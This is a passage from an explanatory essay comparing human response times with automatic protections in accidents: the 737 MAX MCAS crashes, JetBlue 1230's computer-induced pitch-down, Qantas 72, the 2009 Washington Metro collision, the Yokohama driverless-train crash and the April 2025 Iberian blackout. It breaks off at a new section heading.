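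The way the stabilizer moved may also have misled the crews. Boeing expected pilots to recognise continuous nose-down trim as a runaway, but MCAS moved the stabilizer for about ten seconds at a time, and the pilots' trim switches worked normally between activations. A pilot could reasonably conclude that the trim was behaving oddly but was still under control.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect the pilots. It saw a similarity to the 2009 crash of Air France 447, an Airbus A330, in the Atlantic. French investigators found that the stream of failure messages did not help that crew connect the fault, blocked airspeed probes, with the right procedure.

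### Why the cutout switches did not save Ethiopian 302

The Ethiopian pilots had guidance that the Lion Air crews had lacked. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered an expanded runaway-stabilizer procedure for the MAX flight manual. The procedure described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and required pilots to set the stabilizer trim switches to cutout and leave them there for the rest of the flight. The crew of Ethiopian 302 discussed the switches after the second MCAS activation and, according to the recorder data, set them to cutout soon after.

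By then the aircraft was badly out of trim. In its 2019 preliminary report, Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau gave the stabilizer's position at each step, on a scale where lower numbers mean more nose-down trim:

| Step | Stabilizer position |
| --- | --- |
| Before MCAS acted | 4.6 |
| After the first activation | 2.1 |
| After the captain's first correction | 2.4 |
| After the second activation | 0.4 |
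| After the captain's second correction | 2.3 |

The captain's second correction reversed almost all of the second MCAS activation, but most of the first remained. About 35 seconds after MCAS first acted, the first officer called for the cutout switches. The switches stopped MCAS but also disconnected the electric trim, the quickest way to correct the remaining error.

From then on the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. They could still move the stabilizer by turning a cockpit wheel by hand, but air pressing on the tail makes the wheel harder to turn as speed increases. The engines were still near take-off thrust. The first officer tried the wheel and said it was not working.

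About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder captured two brief nose-up trim inputs from the pilots' electric switches. The NTSB takes this as a sign that the cutout switches were no longer in the cutout position. The inputs were too short to correct the trim. Five seconds later, MCAS acted again and the nose began to drop.

The required time for this failure must therefore include restoring the trim as well as stopping MCAS. A crew that used the cutout switches in the first second or two would have had little to correct afterwards, but one that used them half a minute later needed to trim electrically before cutting out the motor. The FAA's expanded procedure noted that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the column forces before moving the switches, but did not require it. A pilot who remembered only the main instruction would go straight to the switches.

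### The dispute over the crew's actions

AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* reports that in 2019 the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, emphasised that the board had not analysed the accident pilots' actions. He described a gap between the assumptions behind the MAX's certification and what the crews had experienced.

In December 2022, Ethiopia's investigators published their final report, which attributed the Ethiopian Airlines crash to the nose-down commands from MCAS. The NTSB agreed in its formal comments that MCAS belonged in the probable cause, but it wanted to add the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and their management of thrust. It thought a crew that handled the event properly under the procedures of the time could have recovered the aircraft. It also criticised the airline's preparation of its pilots after the Lion Air crash. The NTSB thought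 a bird had probably struck the sensor, while the Ethiopian investigators thought the sensor had an electrical fault.

The stabilizer positions support the American argument. The captain had working electric trim for about half a minute and stopped using it when the aircraft was only partly back in trim. Holding the switch longer would have reduced the force on the column, and less thrust would have kept the speed down, making the hand wheel easier to turn. A final report without these points would leave out something pilots could learn from.

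The crew's mistakes partly explain why Ethiopian 302 crashed, but they don't show that the design was acceptable. One bad sensor could put a crew in that situation because the design was based on the assumption that crews would not make such mistakes. The NRC distinguishes between feasible and reliable actions. Recovery was feasible, since one of the three crews managed it. To rely on it, Boeing needed evidence that ordinary crews would nearly always recover with the stick shaker running and two sets of instruments disagreeing, and it had not tested that. Three flights are too few to estimate a success rate, but no regulator would accept a rate anywhere near one in three.

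### The redesign and the rules on response time

Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. Boeing's new software compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The sensors differed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flights and 59 on Ethiopian 302, so the new software would have kept MCAS off on all three flights. If both sensors show a high angle, MCAS now acts only once, and Boeing limited its effect so that pilots can always overcome it with the column. The FAA also required simulator training.

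For this fault, the redesign removes the need for a fast response, which is better than asking pilots to respond faster. A faulty sensor can still set off the stick shaker on its side, because comparing two sensors reveals a disagreement but not which one is wrong. European and Canadian regulators let pilots silence a false stick shaker by pulling a circuit breaker. In December 2022 the US Congress required a more permanent solution. Boeing has to equip the MAX with both a calculated angle-of-attack value, as a further check, and a way to silence the false warning. Owners of existing aircraft have three years from the certification of the MAX 10 to add them.

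The assumption that pilots will respond immediately and correctly is harder to change for all airliners. In 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It said that manufacturers relying on this assumption, for the MAX or any other airliner, should consider every alert that might accompany a failure. It also said the FAA should develop methods for checking such assumptions and write them into its rules, and should set standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which action is most urgent. The magazine Aerospace America reported that the board wanted the tests with all the alerts done on the MAX before it returned to service.

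In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, Congress directed the FAA to require manufacturers to consider "realistic pilot response times" when they assess significant design changes. In August 2024 the FAA published a new rule on system safety assessments, which mainly makes the treatment of failures more consistent across aircraft systems. Neither the law nor the rule defines a realistic response time in seconds.

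Replacing four seconds with another universal response time might be no improvement, because pilots can follow a clear order to climb within two seconds, but some never work out an ambiguous fault. A realistic time has to come from testing the particular failure with all the alarms it triggers, which is what the NTSB asked for.

### Five seconds on JetBlue 1230

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Gulf of Mexico, in smooth air and with the autopilot on. The nose suddenly dropped, and the aircraft lost about 100 feet. Of the 124 people on board, 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, which the independent website NTSB Reports (2025) reproduces. The crew diverted to Tampa and landed without further trouble.

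The A320's pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected the descent, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a report by France's air accident investigation bureau (BEA). The autopilot never disconnected, so the pilots did not take over. They made their first important decision, to divert, after the danger had passed.

*The Mysterious Case of the JetBlue Flight That Went Into Free Fall* (Wise, 2026) reports that a service cart pinned a flight attendant against the ceiling until the aircraft levelled out and both fell to the floor. Two passengers with loose seat belts hit their heads on the panel above them. One thought she had spent 30 or 40 seconds in the air.

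The violent part must have lasted a few seconds at most. To throw people upward, an aircraft has to accelerate downward faster than a falling object, which takes about 2.5 seconds to fall 100 feet from rest. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet altogether, so it can't have kept up that acceleration for much longer than 2.5 seconds.

The available time for preventing injuries was shorter still. Suppose, for illustration, that the dive made unbelted passengers rise toward the ceiling at half the normal acceleration of gravity. Someone with a metre of space overhead would hit it after

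√( 2 × 1 / 4.9 ) ≈ 0.6 seconds.

Pilots take two to three seconds just to notice an urgent alert, but within about a second it was too late to prevent the injuries in the cabin. No pilot could have reacted in time, however well trained. The automation was also too slow to prevent the injuries, although it was fast enough to save the aircraft. Only a tight seat belt or software that blocked the bad command before it reached the tail could have protected the passengers.

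### What made the A320 pitch down?

The A320 has two elevator and aileron computers, or ELACs. One controls pitch while the other monitors it and can take over. According to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, JetBlue identified the second computer as faulty and replaced it. Investigators then sent the computers to their manufacturer, Thales, in France. Wise reports that the engineers found no physical damage.

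On 28 November, Airbus (2025) told airlines in its *Alert Operators Transmission* that solar flares could disturb the computer when it ran a software version called L104. In the worst case, the elevator might move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. The suspected mechanism is a bit flip, in which a particle of radiation strikes a chip and changes a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. If the altered number describes the aircraft's motion, the computer may correct for a climb that isn't happening.

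SIDC, Belgium's centre for solar and space-weather data, notes that no solar proton event was in progress in late October, and reports that most specialists therefore thought a cosmic ray from outside the solar system was a more likely cause than solar radiation. Wise describes such a particle's path from an exploding star to a memory cell in the aircraft, but nobody observed it, and a bit flip leaves no trace once the computer overwrites the memory. Investigators reached the bit-flip explanation by eliminating others. The space physicist Matthew Owens, quoted in Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?*, said it was still unknown whether a bit flip caused the event.

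AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that three passengers who dispute the radiation account are suing JetBlue, Airbus and Thales. Their lawyers point out that the French investigators mentioned a switch from one ELAC to the other, but not radiation. The lawyers also allege that JetBlue knew of a recurring fault during such switches across its fleet.

The French statement gives this claim limited support. BEA wrote that the pitch-down "likely occurred during an ELAC switchover", but labelled this as preliminary data from the American authorities. The NTSB had said the same on 7 November, three weeks before Airbus announced its findings. Both explanations could be true, because a bit flip in one computer could have triggered the switch to the other. It would then still be unclear whether the switch caused the dive or ended it. Wise says it ended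 the dive. The lawsuit's separate allegation that JetBlue knew of earlier cases has not yet been proven.

EASA states that a software update made the computer susceptible and that the problem appeared on JetBlue 1230. The NTSB was more cautious in its preliminary account, where it called the software design a "possible contributing factor". According to Wise, the board had still not issued its final report by August 2026.

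Designers normally expect radiation to flip bits in a computer's memory and guard against it, so software that lacks these guards can make an aircraft vulnerable. Dewi Daniels, an engineer who specialises in safety-critical software, describes the usual defences in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026). In one, three computer channels perform the same calculation and a voter rejects a result that differs from the other two. When Daniels worked on the A380's landing gear, his team kept three copies of all critical data so that the software could detect a corrupted copy and restore it. He suspects that L104 introduced a function without such checks, but he presents this as a guess.

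How quickly these defences act can determine whether passengers are hurt. Voting can reject a wrong value before the elevator moves, whereas a second computer that takes over after the first has moved the elevator can only correct the resulting change in pitch. On JetBlue 1230, people hit the ceiling before that correction was complete.

EASA and the FAA ordered airlines to replace or modify each affected computer, rather than asking pilots to learn a new response. EASA required this before the aircraft's next flight, except for short flights without passengers to reach a workshop. Airlines returned to an earlier software version, L103+. Wise counts about 6,000 affected aircraft, and most went back into service within days. The FAA (2026) published its order as a regular directive in January. EASA later replaced its own order with *AD 2026-0134* (2026), which keeps the ban on L104 but allows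 other versions besides L103+.

After Lion Air 610, by contrast, the FAA left MCAS in service and told pilots more about how to respond. This approach depended on pilots responding in time, and Ethiopian 302 crashed four months later. The comparison is a little unfair to the FAA, because Airbus had a safe older version ready to reinstall, while Boeing had to redesign MCAS. But the FAA could still have grounded the MAX in November 2018.

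### Qantas 72

A similar pitch-down had injured many more people 17 years earlier. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean. More than 100 passengers were hurt, according to SIDC. Australian investigators considered a bit flip extremely unlikely. Their final report, published in December 2011, attributed the event to a malfunctioning air-data unit that supplied false angle-of-attack values and to a design limitation in the flight-control computers' software, which failed to filter those values out.

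On Qantas 72, as on the MAX, a false angle of attack led the automation to push the nose down, but the injuries came within seconds, as they did on JetBlue 1230. A MAX crew that understood the fault in the first minute could still land with everybody unhurt. On Qantas 72, that would have been too late for anyone out of their seat.

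## The Washington Metro collision of 2009 and a driverless train in Yokohama

Unlike an aircraft, a train can stop and stay where it is. But stopping takes time and distance, and on a fast line a driver who waits to see an obstacle usually can't stop before reaching it. Railways therefore rely on equipment that detects where trains are and brakes them automatically. In Washington in 2009, that equipment failed to detect a stationary train and sent another toward it at up to 55 mph. In Yokohama ten years later, a train with no staff aboard left a terminus in the wrong direction, and none of its automatic brakes engaged before it hit the end of the track.

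### How far a train travels before it stops

If a train is moving at speed v, the driver takes t seconds to react and the brakes then slow the train at a steady rate a,

Stopping distance = v × t + v² / 2a

The first term is the distance covered before the brakes come on, and the second is the distance covered during braking, which takes v / a seconds. The table uses an assumed reaction time of 2.7 seconds, the average for car drivers in the collection by Zhang and colleagues. The braking rates are round figures and don't describe any particular train.

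| Speed | Braking rate | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Braking time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 km/h | 1.3 m/s² | 60 m | 190 m | 17 s |
| 160 km/h | 1 m/s² | 120 m | 990 m | 44 s |
| 300 km/h | 1 m/s² | 225 m | 3,470 m | 83 s |

The distance a train covers while the driver reacts is about a quarter of its stopping distance at 80 km/h but only 6% at 300 km/h, so a quicker driver would make little difference on a fast train. If a driver at 300 km/h can see one kilometre ahead and takes 2.7 seconds to react to an obstacle, the train will still be doing about 264 km/h when it hits. With the same view and reaction time, the driver could stop in time only at speeds up to about 150 km/h.

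Signals beside the track can warn a driver about something several kilometres away, but if a signal is legible from 300 metres, a driver at 300 km/h has less than four seconds to read it. Fast lines therefore show the permitted speed in the cab, where it stays in view, and the train brakes automatically if it exceeds that speed. In Japan this is called automatic train control, and grape Japan reports that the Shinkansen bullet trains use it.

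Such a system removes the driver's reaction time from the sum, but it can only protect a train from obstacles it detects.

### The train that disappeared at Fort Totten

The Washington Metro divides its track into sections, each with its own *track circuit*. A transmitter at one end sends an electrical signal through the rails to a receiver at the other. When a train enters the section, its wheels divert the signal, the receiver no longer picks it up, and the system treats the section as occupied. Trackside equipment then sends following trains a speed limit low enough to keep them apart. If the transmitter fails, the receiver also gets no signal, so the system treats an empty section as occupied and stops trains unnecessarily.

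The fault near Fort Totten station had the opposite effect. According to the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the circuit's electronic modules had begun to oscillate and produce a false signal that resembled the real one. The receiver responded to it as it would to the real signal, so the section registered as empty even with a train in it.

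On 22 June 2009, during the evening rush, train 214 was following another train closely toward Fort Totten. When it entered the faulty section, it stopped receiving speed commands, because the system sends them only to sections where it detects a train. A train without a command defaults to a limit of zero, so train 214 stopped with its whole length inside a section that the system registered as empty. Its operator assumed he was being held for the train in front.

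Train 112 was behind it, running under automatic control.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 4:56:41 pm | The speed command for train 112 drops from 55 mph to zero |
| 4:57:03 | Train 112 comes to a stop (calculated) |
| 4:57:20 | The command returns to 55 mph, with train 214 standing ahead |
| 4:58:08 | The electrified rail loses power because of the collision |

While train 112 was standing, its operator told passengers that another train was ahead and they would be moving shortly. When the command returned 17 seconds later, it looked the same as it would have if the other train had moved on. Her train accelerated by itself, and she pressed the emergency brake before the impact, but the NTSB calculated from the damage that the train was still going 49 mph when it hit. She and eight passengers died, and 52 people were taken to hospital.

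### Could the operator have stopped in time?

The collision happened on a curve. Investigators put two similar trains on the same track at the same time of day and found that the operator could have seen part of train 214 from about 1,180 feet (360 metres). She could not have seen the whole rear end, including both red lights, until she was 470 feet (143 metres) away.

Train 112 had no data recorder, so the NTSB could not determine when the operator braked. In its simulations, the trains would still have collided at about 24 mph if she had braked as soon as the stopped train was in full view, and at about 44 mph if she had braked three seconds later.

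Those two results allow a rough estimate of the last point at which braking could have prevented the collision. They fit a train travelling at 55 mph that takes a little under half a second to begin slowing and then loses speed at about 1.8 m/s². Such a train needs about 570 feet to stop, so an operator who waited until the whole rear of train 214 was visible would have braked about 100 feet too late.

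When the operator first had a partial view of the train ahead, from 1,180 feet, she had about seven and a half seconds to press the button and still stop short. Car drivers usually respond to a warning well within that time, so a prompt operator could have stopped. But her only warning was the sight of the train, and a partial view on a curve may not have been enough to tell which track it was on, because there was another Metro track beside hers and a freight track on each side of the pair. In the NRC's terms, stopping was feasible but not reliable.

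Given an impact speed of 49 mph, the same arithmetic suggests that she began braking about two seconds before the collision, some four seconds after the train ahead came into full view. The speed was estimated from wreckage, and an error of 2 mph would shift the braking time by about half a second. Four seconds is not an unusually slow response to something that the control system was supposed to make impossible. The NTSB's statement of probable cause names the track circuit and the transit authority's failure to test such circuits properly, and does not mention the operator.

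Even braking too late to avoid the collision would have helped, because a collision at 24 mph has about a quarter of the energy of one at 49 mph. It might still have been serious. The front car of train 112 was of the oldest type in the fleet, and the transit authority later estimated that the body of such a car might begin to fail at 12 to 15 mph. In the actual collision at Fort Totten, the car lost 63 feet of its 75-foot length.

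After the accident, the authority ordered operators to drive all trains manually until it could be sure of the control system. An operator who is driving presumably watches the track more closely than one who is supervising, and so could react a second or two sooner. But the operator still can't see any further around a curve, and trains in the normal manual mode receive their speed limits from the same track circuits.

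### Eight thousand warnings a week

After the false command reached train 112, anyone who knew about it would have had about 40 seconds to get the train stopped. The operator could see nothing wrong for the first 33 seconds. Staff in the downtown control centre had a display of the whole line, with software designed to warn them when a track circuit wrongly showed as empty.

The computer issued about 3,000 such warnings a week, plus about 5,000 for circuits that wrongly reported a train. Together that makes one warning every 76 seconds across the network. Three consoles shared them, so each would have received about one every four minutes if they were evenly spread. A controller can read alarms at that rate, but nearly all of these came from circuits that flickered between "occupied" and "empty" without endangering anyone. About 100 of the 3,000 circuits produced most of them. The transit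 authority had classed the alarms as minor. If nobody acknowledged a minor alarm within 60 seconds, the computer acknowledged and deleted it, leaving only a coloured symbol on the screen while the fault persisted.

The software also removed a train from the display, without an alarm, if all signs of it disappeared and did not return within 30 seconds. This made sense for the more than 1,000 "ghost" trains that flickering circuits created each week, but a real train that the circuits had stopped detecting could look the same.

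A perfect alarm might not have saved train 112 either. Controllers could not change the speed commands, which came from equipment beside the track. Within 40 seconds, someone would have had to notice the alarm, realise that the system had lost track of a real train, work out which train was behind it and radio its operator, who would then have had to brake.

The people who maintained the track had much longer to act. Five days earlier, on 17 June, a crew had replaced a component of this circuit at Fort Totten. From then on the circuit failed to detect almost every train that passed, more than 1,000 going by the usual timetable. Each one lost its speed command, coasted into the next section, was detected again and carried on normally. There is no record that any operator reported it. The fault became dangerous when train 214 stopped on the faulty circuit.

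The crew had noticed that the circuit was flickering and stayed to watch two trains go by. They believed the system had detected both, although the recorded data show that it missed the first. They reported the flickering and went off duty. The maintenance desk opened a work order at 6:50 that morning, but nobody had acted on it by the time of the collision. It was not linked to an incident ticket, so it never appeared on the lists managers reviewed. Technicians who tested the circuit later the same day did not know about the work order. They simulated a train near one end of the section, where the circuit still worked. After the collision, investigators simulated a train in the middle, and the circuit missed it.

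The authority had known about this kind of failure for four years. In June 2005, a track circuit in the tunnel between Foggy Bottom and Rosslyn stations stopped detecting trains in the middle of its length. Two operators whose trains were under automatic control each saw a stationary train ahead, realised that their own train was not slowing down, and braked. By their own estimates, they stopped about 50 feet and 20 feet short. If the second train was doing 30 mph when its operator reacted, reacting half a second later would have used up the 20 feet.

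An engineer learned of the problem about an hour and a half later, when he overheard someone mention the emergency braking. He and his colleagues then issued a bulletin requiring technicians to test the middle of each circuit as well as the end, and developed software to search past records for circuits that had failed to detect a train. It flagged any section that became "empty" less than three seconds after the next one became "occupied". A four-car train is about 300 feet long and needs three and a half seconds to clear the boundary even at the line's top speed of 59 mph, so a shorter interval means the circuit had stopped detecting it.

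None of the technicians the NTSB interviewed after Fort Totten knew about the improved test. The engineers had recommended running the software once a month, and managers said this was happening, but the authority could find no records of it. A monthly check would have had only about a one-in-six chance of falling within the five days. A daily check would almost certainly have found the fault, since nearly every train was triggering it. The NTSB concluded that the improved test would also have revealed the fault if the crews had used it after their recent work. Either the daily check or the improved test would have given people days to act.

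### The wrong way out of Shin-Sugita

The Kanazawa Seaside Line in Yokohama has run without drivers since 1994. On 1 June 2019, a five-car train with 25 passengers was due to leave its terminus, Shin-Sugita, at 20:15. It set off backward and hit the buffer stop at the end of the track, injuring 17 people, 12 of whom needed more than 30 days of treatment.

The next day, The Japan Times (2019) reported the operating company's first account, which was that the control system had ordered the train to change direction and the train had sent back a signal confirming the change. Both statements were correct, and the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway accident with casualty in the premises of Shin-Sugita station* (2021) explains how the train could confirm the change but still travel in the original direction.

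Two cables signaled the motors' direction, one for outbound travel and one for the return. The outbound cable had been rubbing against a steel edge inside the front car, probably since the train was built, and about an hour before the accident its insulation wore through and it broke. The break had no effect at first because, when neither cable was live, the motor controller kept the last direction it had received. The train finished its outbound trip and returned normally using the other cable. At Shin-Sugita, the system sent the command to go outbound again. With the outbound cable broken, the controller received no new direction, so it kept the return direction and drove the train toward the buffers as soon as it received the command for power.

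The confirmation came from a different, intact cable, which selected the driving desk at the leading end of the train. It therefore showed that the correct end was set as the front, but not which way the motors would turn.

According to the event recorder, the train started moving at 20:14:57 and hit the buffers at 20:15:05, after travelling about 24.5 metres and reaching 25 km/h. The buffers were designed for impacts of up to 10 km/h. The two dispatchers on duty received no alarm before the train departed. The first sign on their screens was a message that the emergency brake had come on. By then the collision had already happened, and its shock had triggered the brake by briefly opening a door in the third car.

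If the train gained speed steadily and could brake at 1.3 m/s², the brakes had to come on within about five seconds of the first movement to stop it before the buffers. An attendant standing at the controls and watching for trouble might have managed that, but a dispatcher who had to spot the movement on one of many screens almost certainly would not have.

Having a person on board does not always prevent this kind of accident either. Washington's trains carry operators, but in 2004 one train rolled backward down a slope for about 2,246 feet and struck another at about 36 mph, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Trains* (2006). If the train accelerated evenly, it rolled for nearly a minute and a half before the collision.

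### Why no automatic brake acted

The Yokohama train had a device for detecting backward movement. It was designed to apply the emergency brake if the train moved against its ordered direction at 3 to 20 km/h for more than a second. If it had worked, it would have stopped the train within about four metres. But it read the ordered direction from the same two cables as the motors. Neither cable was live, so the device had no ordered direction to compare the movement with and did not apply the brake.

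A second protection covered trains that overran the platform. An antenna on the train would pick up a stop signal when it entered the last stretch of track. The system had switched to the antenna in the car it treated as the leading car, but that car was now at the back. When the train touched the buffers, that antenna was still 86 millimetres short of the last stretch. It entered the stretch as the train pushed the buffers back, but the equipment needed about half a second to recognise a new signal, and by then the train had almost stopped.

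An hour before the accident, the cable wore through and short-circuited against the steel. This could have tripped a circuit breaker, cutting the power and applying the emergency brake. But the breaker also supplied the motor controllers, so it was rated at 15 amps, and the surge of about 65 amps lasted only 0.27 seconds, too briefly to trip it. The Japan Transport Safety Board thought that a separate 5-amp breaker for the direction circuit would very likely have tripped, which would probably have prevented the accident.

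The board traced these gaps to the design process. The operating company, the train's manufacturer and the suppliers held 63 meetings about the design, but they never settled who was responsible for checking how the parts worked together. The supplier of the motor controller assumed that another circuit would confirm the direction before signalling for power, as on ordinary trains. The manufacturer regarded the backward-movement detector as an important protection, but the detector's supplier regarded it as a secondary aid, based on one for ordinary trains, where a driver would notice a train going the wrong way. Each device worked as its supplier intended. The older trains on the same line would have stayed in the station, because their controllers did not store a direction.

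Six other operators of driverless lines in Japan already compared several sources of information about a train's direction and kept the train stationary if the sources disagreed. After the accident, the Yokohama company made similar changes. The train now reports its direction from the two cables that control the motors, and it cannot depart unless one of them is live. The motor controllers no longer supply power based on a stored direction, and the emergency brake comes on if the train moves while both cables are dead. The company also inspected the wiring on every train of this type and added padding where cables ran close to metal.

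## The Iberian power blackout of April 2025

When mainland Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, automatic protection did act, unlike the train's automatic brakes in Yokohama, none of which came on. It disconnected one power plant after another because the voltage was too high, and every disconnection raised the voltage further. The grid collapsed at 12:33:24 p.m., 27 seconds after the first large group of plants was disconnected. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) puts the number of people affected at 55 million. Power took up to 16 hours to return in some regions of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

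A panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the event as the first of its kind. Bialek points out that in large blackouts, such as Italy's in 2003, power lines usually disconnect one after another. In Spain it was mostly generators that disconnected, because of overvoltage.

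### Why a lightly loaded grid has a high voltage

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a wire. Spain's main transmission lines run at about 400 kilovolts (kV), and a much higher voltage can damage connected equipment. The current swings back and forth 50 times a second. Coils and long power lines take in energy during one part of each swing and give it back in the next. Engineers call this exchange *reactive power* and measure it in megavars (MVAr) to distinguish it from the megawatts (MW) that run motors and heat homes.

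Reactive power does no useful work, but it largely determines the voltage. If the equipment in an area supplies more of it than other equipment absorbs, the voltage there rises. A power line does both at once, roughly as follows:

Net reactive power supplied by a line ≈ B × V² − X × I²

V is the voltage, I is the current, and B and X are fixed properties of the line. The first term hardly changes during the day, but the second depends heavily on the current. If the current halves, the line absorbs only a quarter as much but still supplies the same amount. A lightly loaded line therefore raises the voltage, and connecting an extra line usually raises it too.

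A *shunt reactor* is a large coil that absorbs reactive power, so connecting one lowers the voltage. It is either on or off. On the Spanish grid, control-room operators decided when to switch each one.

Power plants can also absorb reactive power. Spanish rules required large gas, coal, nuclear and hydroelectric plants to adjust their absorption in response to the voltage. Wind and solar plants instead ran at a fixed *power factor*, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. In *The Iberian Blackout*, Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate that a plant with a power factor of 0.98 absorbs about 0.2 MVAr for each megawatt it generates. If such plants cut their output by 500 MW, the grid loses about 100 MVAr of absorption, even if its voltage is already too high.

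### Half an hour in which operators could act

The trouble began at 12:03, when voltages in Spain started to swing about 0.6 times a second, by as much as 30 kV. The swings lasted 4 minutes and 42 seconds, according to Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025). Red Eléctrica operates the Spanish grid, so it has an interest in how the blackout is explained, but its report gives the most detailed account of what the control room did.

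The operators followed a protocol they shared with their French counterparts. They connected more 400 kV lines, cut exports to France by 800 MW and changed the setting of a direct-current link between the two countries. The swings had also lowered the average voltage, so the operators disconnected some shunt reactors to raise it. At 12:16 the oscillation returned, and they disconnected more reactors. A slower oscillation, at 0.2 swings a second, began at 12:19. They connected more lines and reduced exports again, this time to Portugal as well.

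By 12:22 the oscillations had died down, but nearly everything the operators had done raised the voltage. The extra lines supplied reactive power, the lines toward France carried less current and so absorbed less reactive power, and fewer reactors were connected. To cut exports, Red Eléctrica chose the cheapest offers to reduce output, which came mainly from solar plants in the south. Because these plants ran at a fixed power factor, they also absorbed less reactive power as their output fell.

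The operators noticed the voltage rise and began to reconnect shunt reactors. They also asked for a gas plant that could regulate voltage, but the quickest one offered in the south needed an hour and a half to start, and another needed two to two and a half hours. The blackout came 11 minutes after the voltage began to rise.

The panel and EPRI disagree about how well the oscillation measures worked. The panel considers them successful. EPRI estimated that damping, or how quickly a swing dies away, was close to zero during the oscillations, and takes this as a sign that the measures were relatively ineffective. An estimate made while the grid is still swinging can't fully show what happened after the measures took effect. But Red Eléctrica later traced the first oscillation to a single solar plant in the province of Badajoz, and says that the oscillation stopped when the plant stabilized.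 If that is right, the operators gave up some of their protection against high voltage to address a problem that could only be fixed at the plant. They didn't know this at 12:03, and leaving a growing oscillation alone would have been dangerous.

An earlier hint of the real danger came between 11:04 and 11:09, when the voltage rose by about 30 kV at some substations and transformers that supply the railway disconnected at two of them, although the 400 kV grid was within its limits. Red Eléctrica calls this a prelude to what came later. Even if somebody had understood it at once and, at 11:05, ordered the gas plant that needed 90 minutes to start, the plant would have been ready at 12:35, two minutes too late. Keeping more reactors connected would have been quicker.

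### From the first trip to the collapse

The main times below come from the panel's media briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). The first and last rows come from Power Magazine's summary of the full report.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12:32:00 | Voltages begin to rise at many points on the grid |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects near Granada |
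| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

No short circuit or other single event started the voltage rise at 12:32. Large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW over 48 seconds, partly to follow their market schedules, and absorbed less reactive power as a result. Smaller wind and solar units cut another 208 MW or disconnected. Some rooftop solar panels probably switched themselves off because of the high voltage, but the control room could not see this.

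Then a transformer near Granada disconnected. The plants connected through it had been absorbing 165 MVAr, and the voltage at that substation rose from just under 418 kV to 424 kV. Nineteen seconds later, the plants near Badajoz disconnected. Red Eléctrica's records show six more disconnections starting less than a second after that, at intervals of between 27 and 233 milliseconds. All six happened within about 0.6 seconds, far less time than pilots need to notice an urgent alert.

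Losing generators also lowered the grid's frequency, which falls when consumption exceeds generation. Large generators across continental Europe turn in step with one another. More power flowed in from France to fill the gap, until the grids on either side of the border could no longer stay in step. The lines between them then disconnected automatically, which completed the collapse of the Spanish and Portuguese grids but kept the French grid from collapsing too.

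### How much time did the operators have?

At 12:32 the operators had about 58% of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity connected. The panel found that they could not connect the rest in time because manual switching requires "processing time". The operators had disconnected some of the unused reactors minutes earlier, when the voltage was low.

A published measurement of how long such a decision takes would help answer this question, but we have none. The closest substitute is an assumption in *The Race between Protection and Control* (Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha, 2026), which allows 30 seconds for a manually switched reactor in its computer models. We can compare this with the time available before the Badajoz disconnections. We assume that a human operator could not have regained control after that point, because the next wave followed within about a second.

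| Start of the clock | Time until 12:33:16 | Margin with a 30-second response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12:22, voltage starts to recover and rise | about 11 minutes | about 10½ minutes |
| 12:32:00, voltage rises quickly | 76 seconds | 46 seconds |
| 12:32:57, first large disconnection | 19 seconds | −11 seconds |

Albustami and Taha report that the panel concluded manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. If that period ended with the collapse at 12:33:24, it began at 12:32:46. An operator who started connecting a reactor then and took 30 seconds would have finished just as the Badajoz plants disconnected. One reactor might not have been enough, and an operator who had to choose among several substations might have needed more than 30 seconds.

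The second row of the table overstates the time operators had to act. They had 76 seconds only if something showed at 12:32:00 that the voltage rise was dangerous, and the main readings didn't. Red Eléctrica's limits allowed 375 to 435 kV on the 400 kV grid, and voltages were still within that range. Near Granada, the voltage was 417.9 kV immediately before the disconnection. pv magazine reports that the operators also had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what the generators were providing.

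So the operators had too little time after the first disconnection and too little warning before it. They had reconnected some reactors, which helped to steady the voltage until 12:32. They had some reason not to connect them all, because the oscillations had just pulled voltages down to the lower limit of 375 kV in places and might have come back.

The overvoltage was too short to count officially as a voltage violation. The voltage in Spain stayed more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, according to a section of the panel's report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026). Under Europe's scale for classifying grid incidents, a violation is recorded only after 30 seconds.

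### Power plants that disconnected to protect themselves

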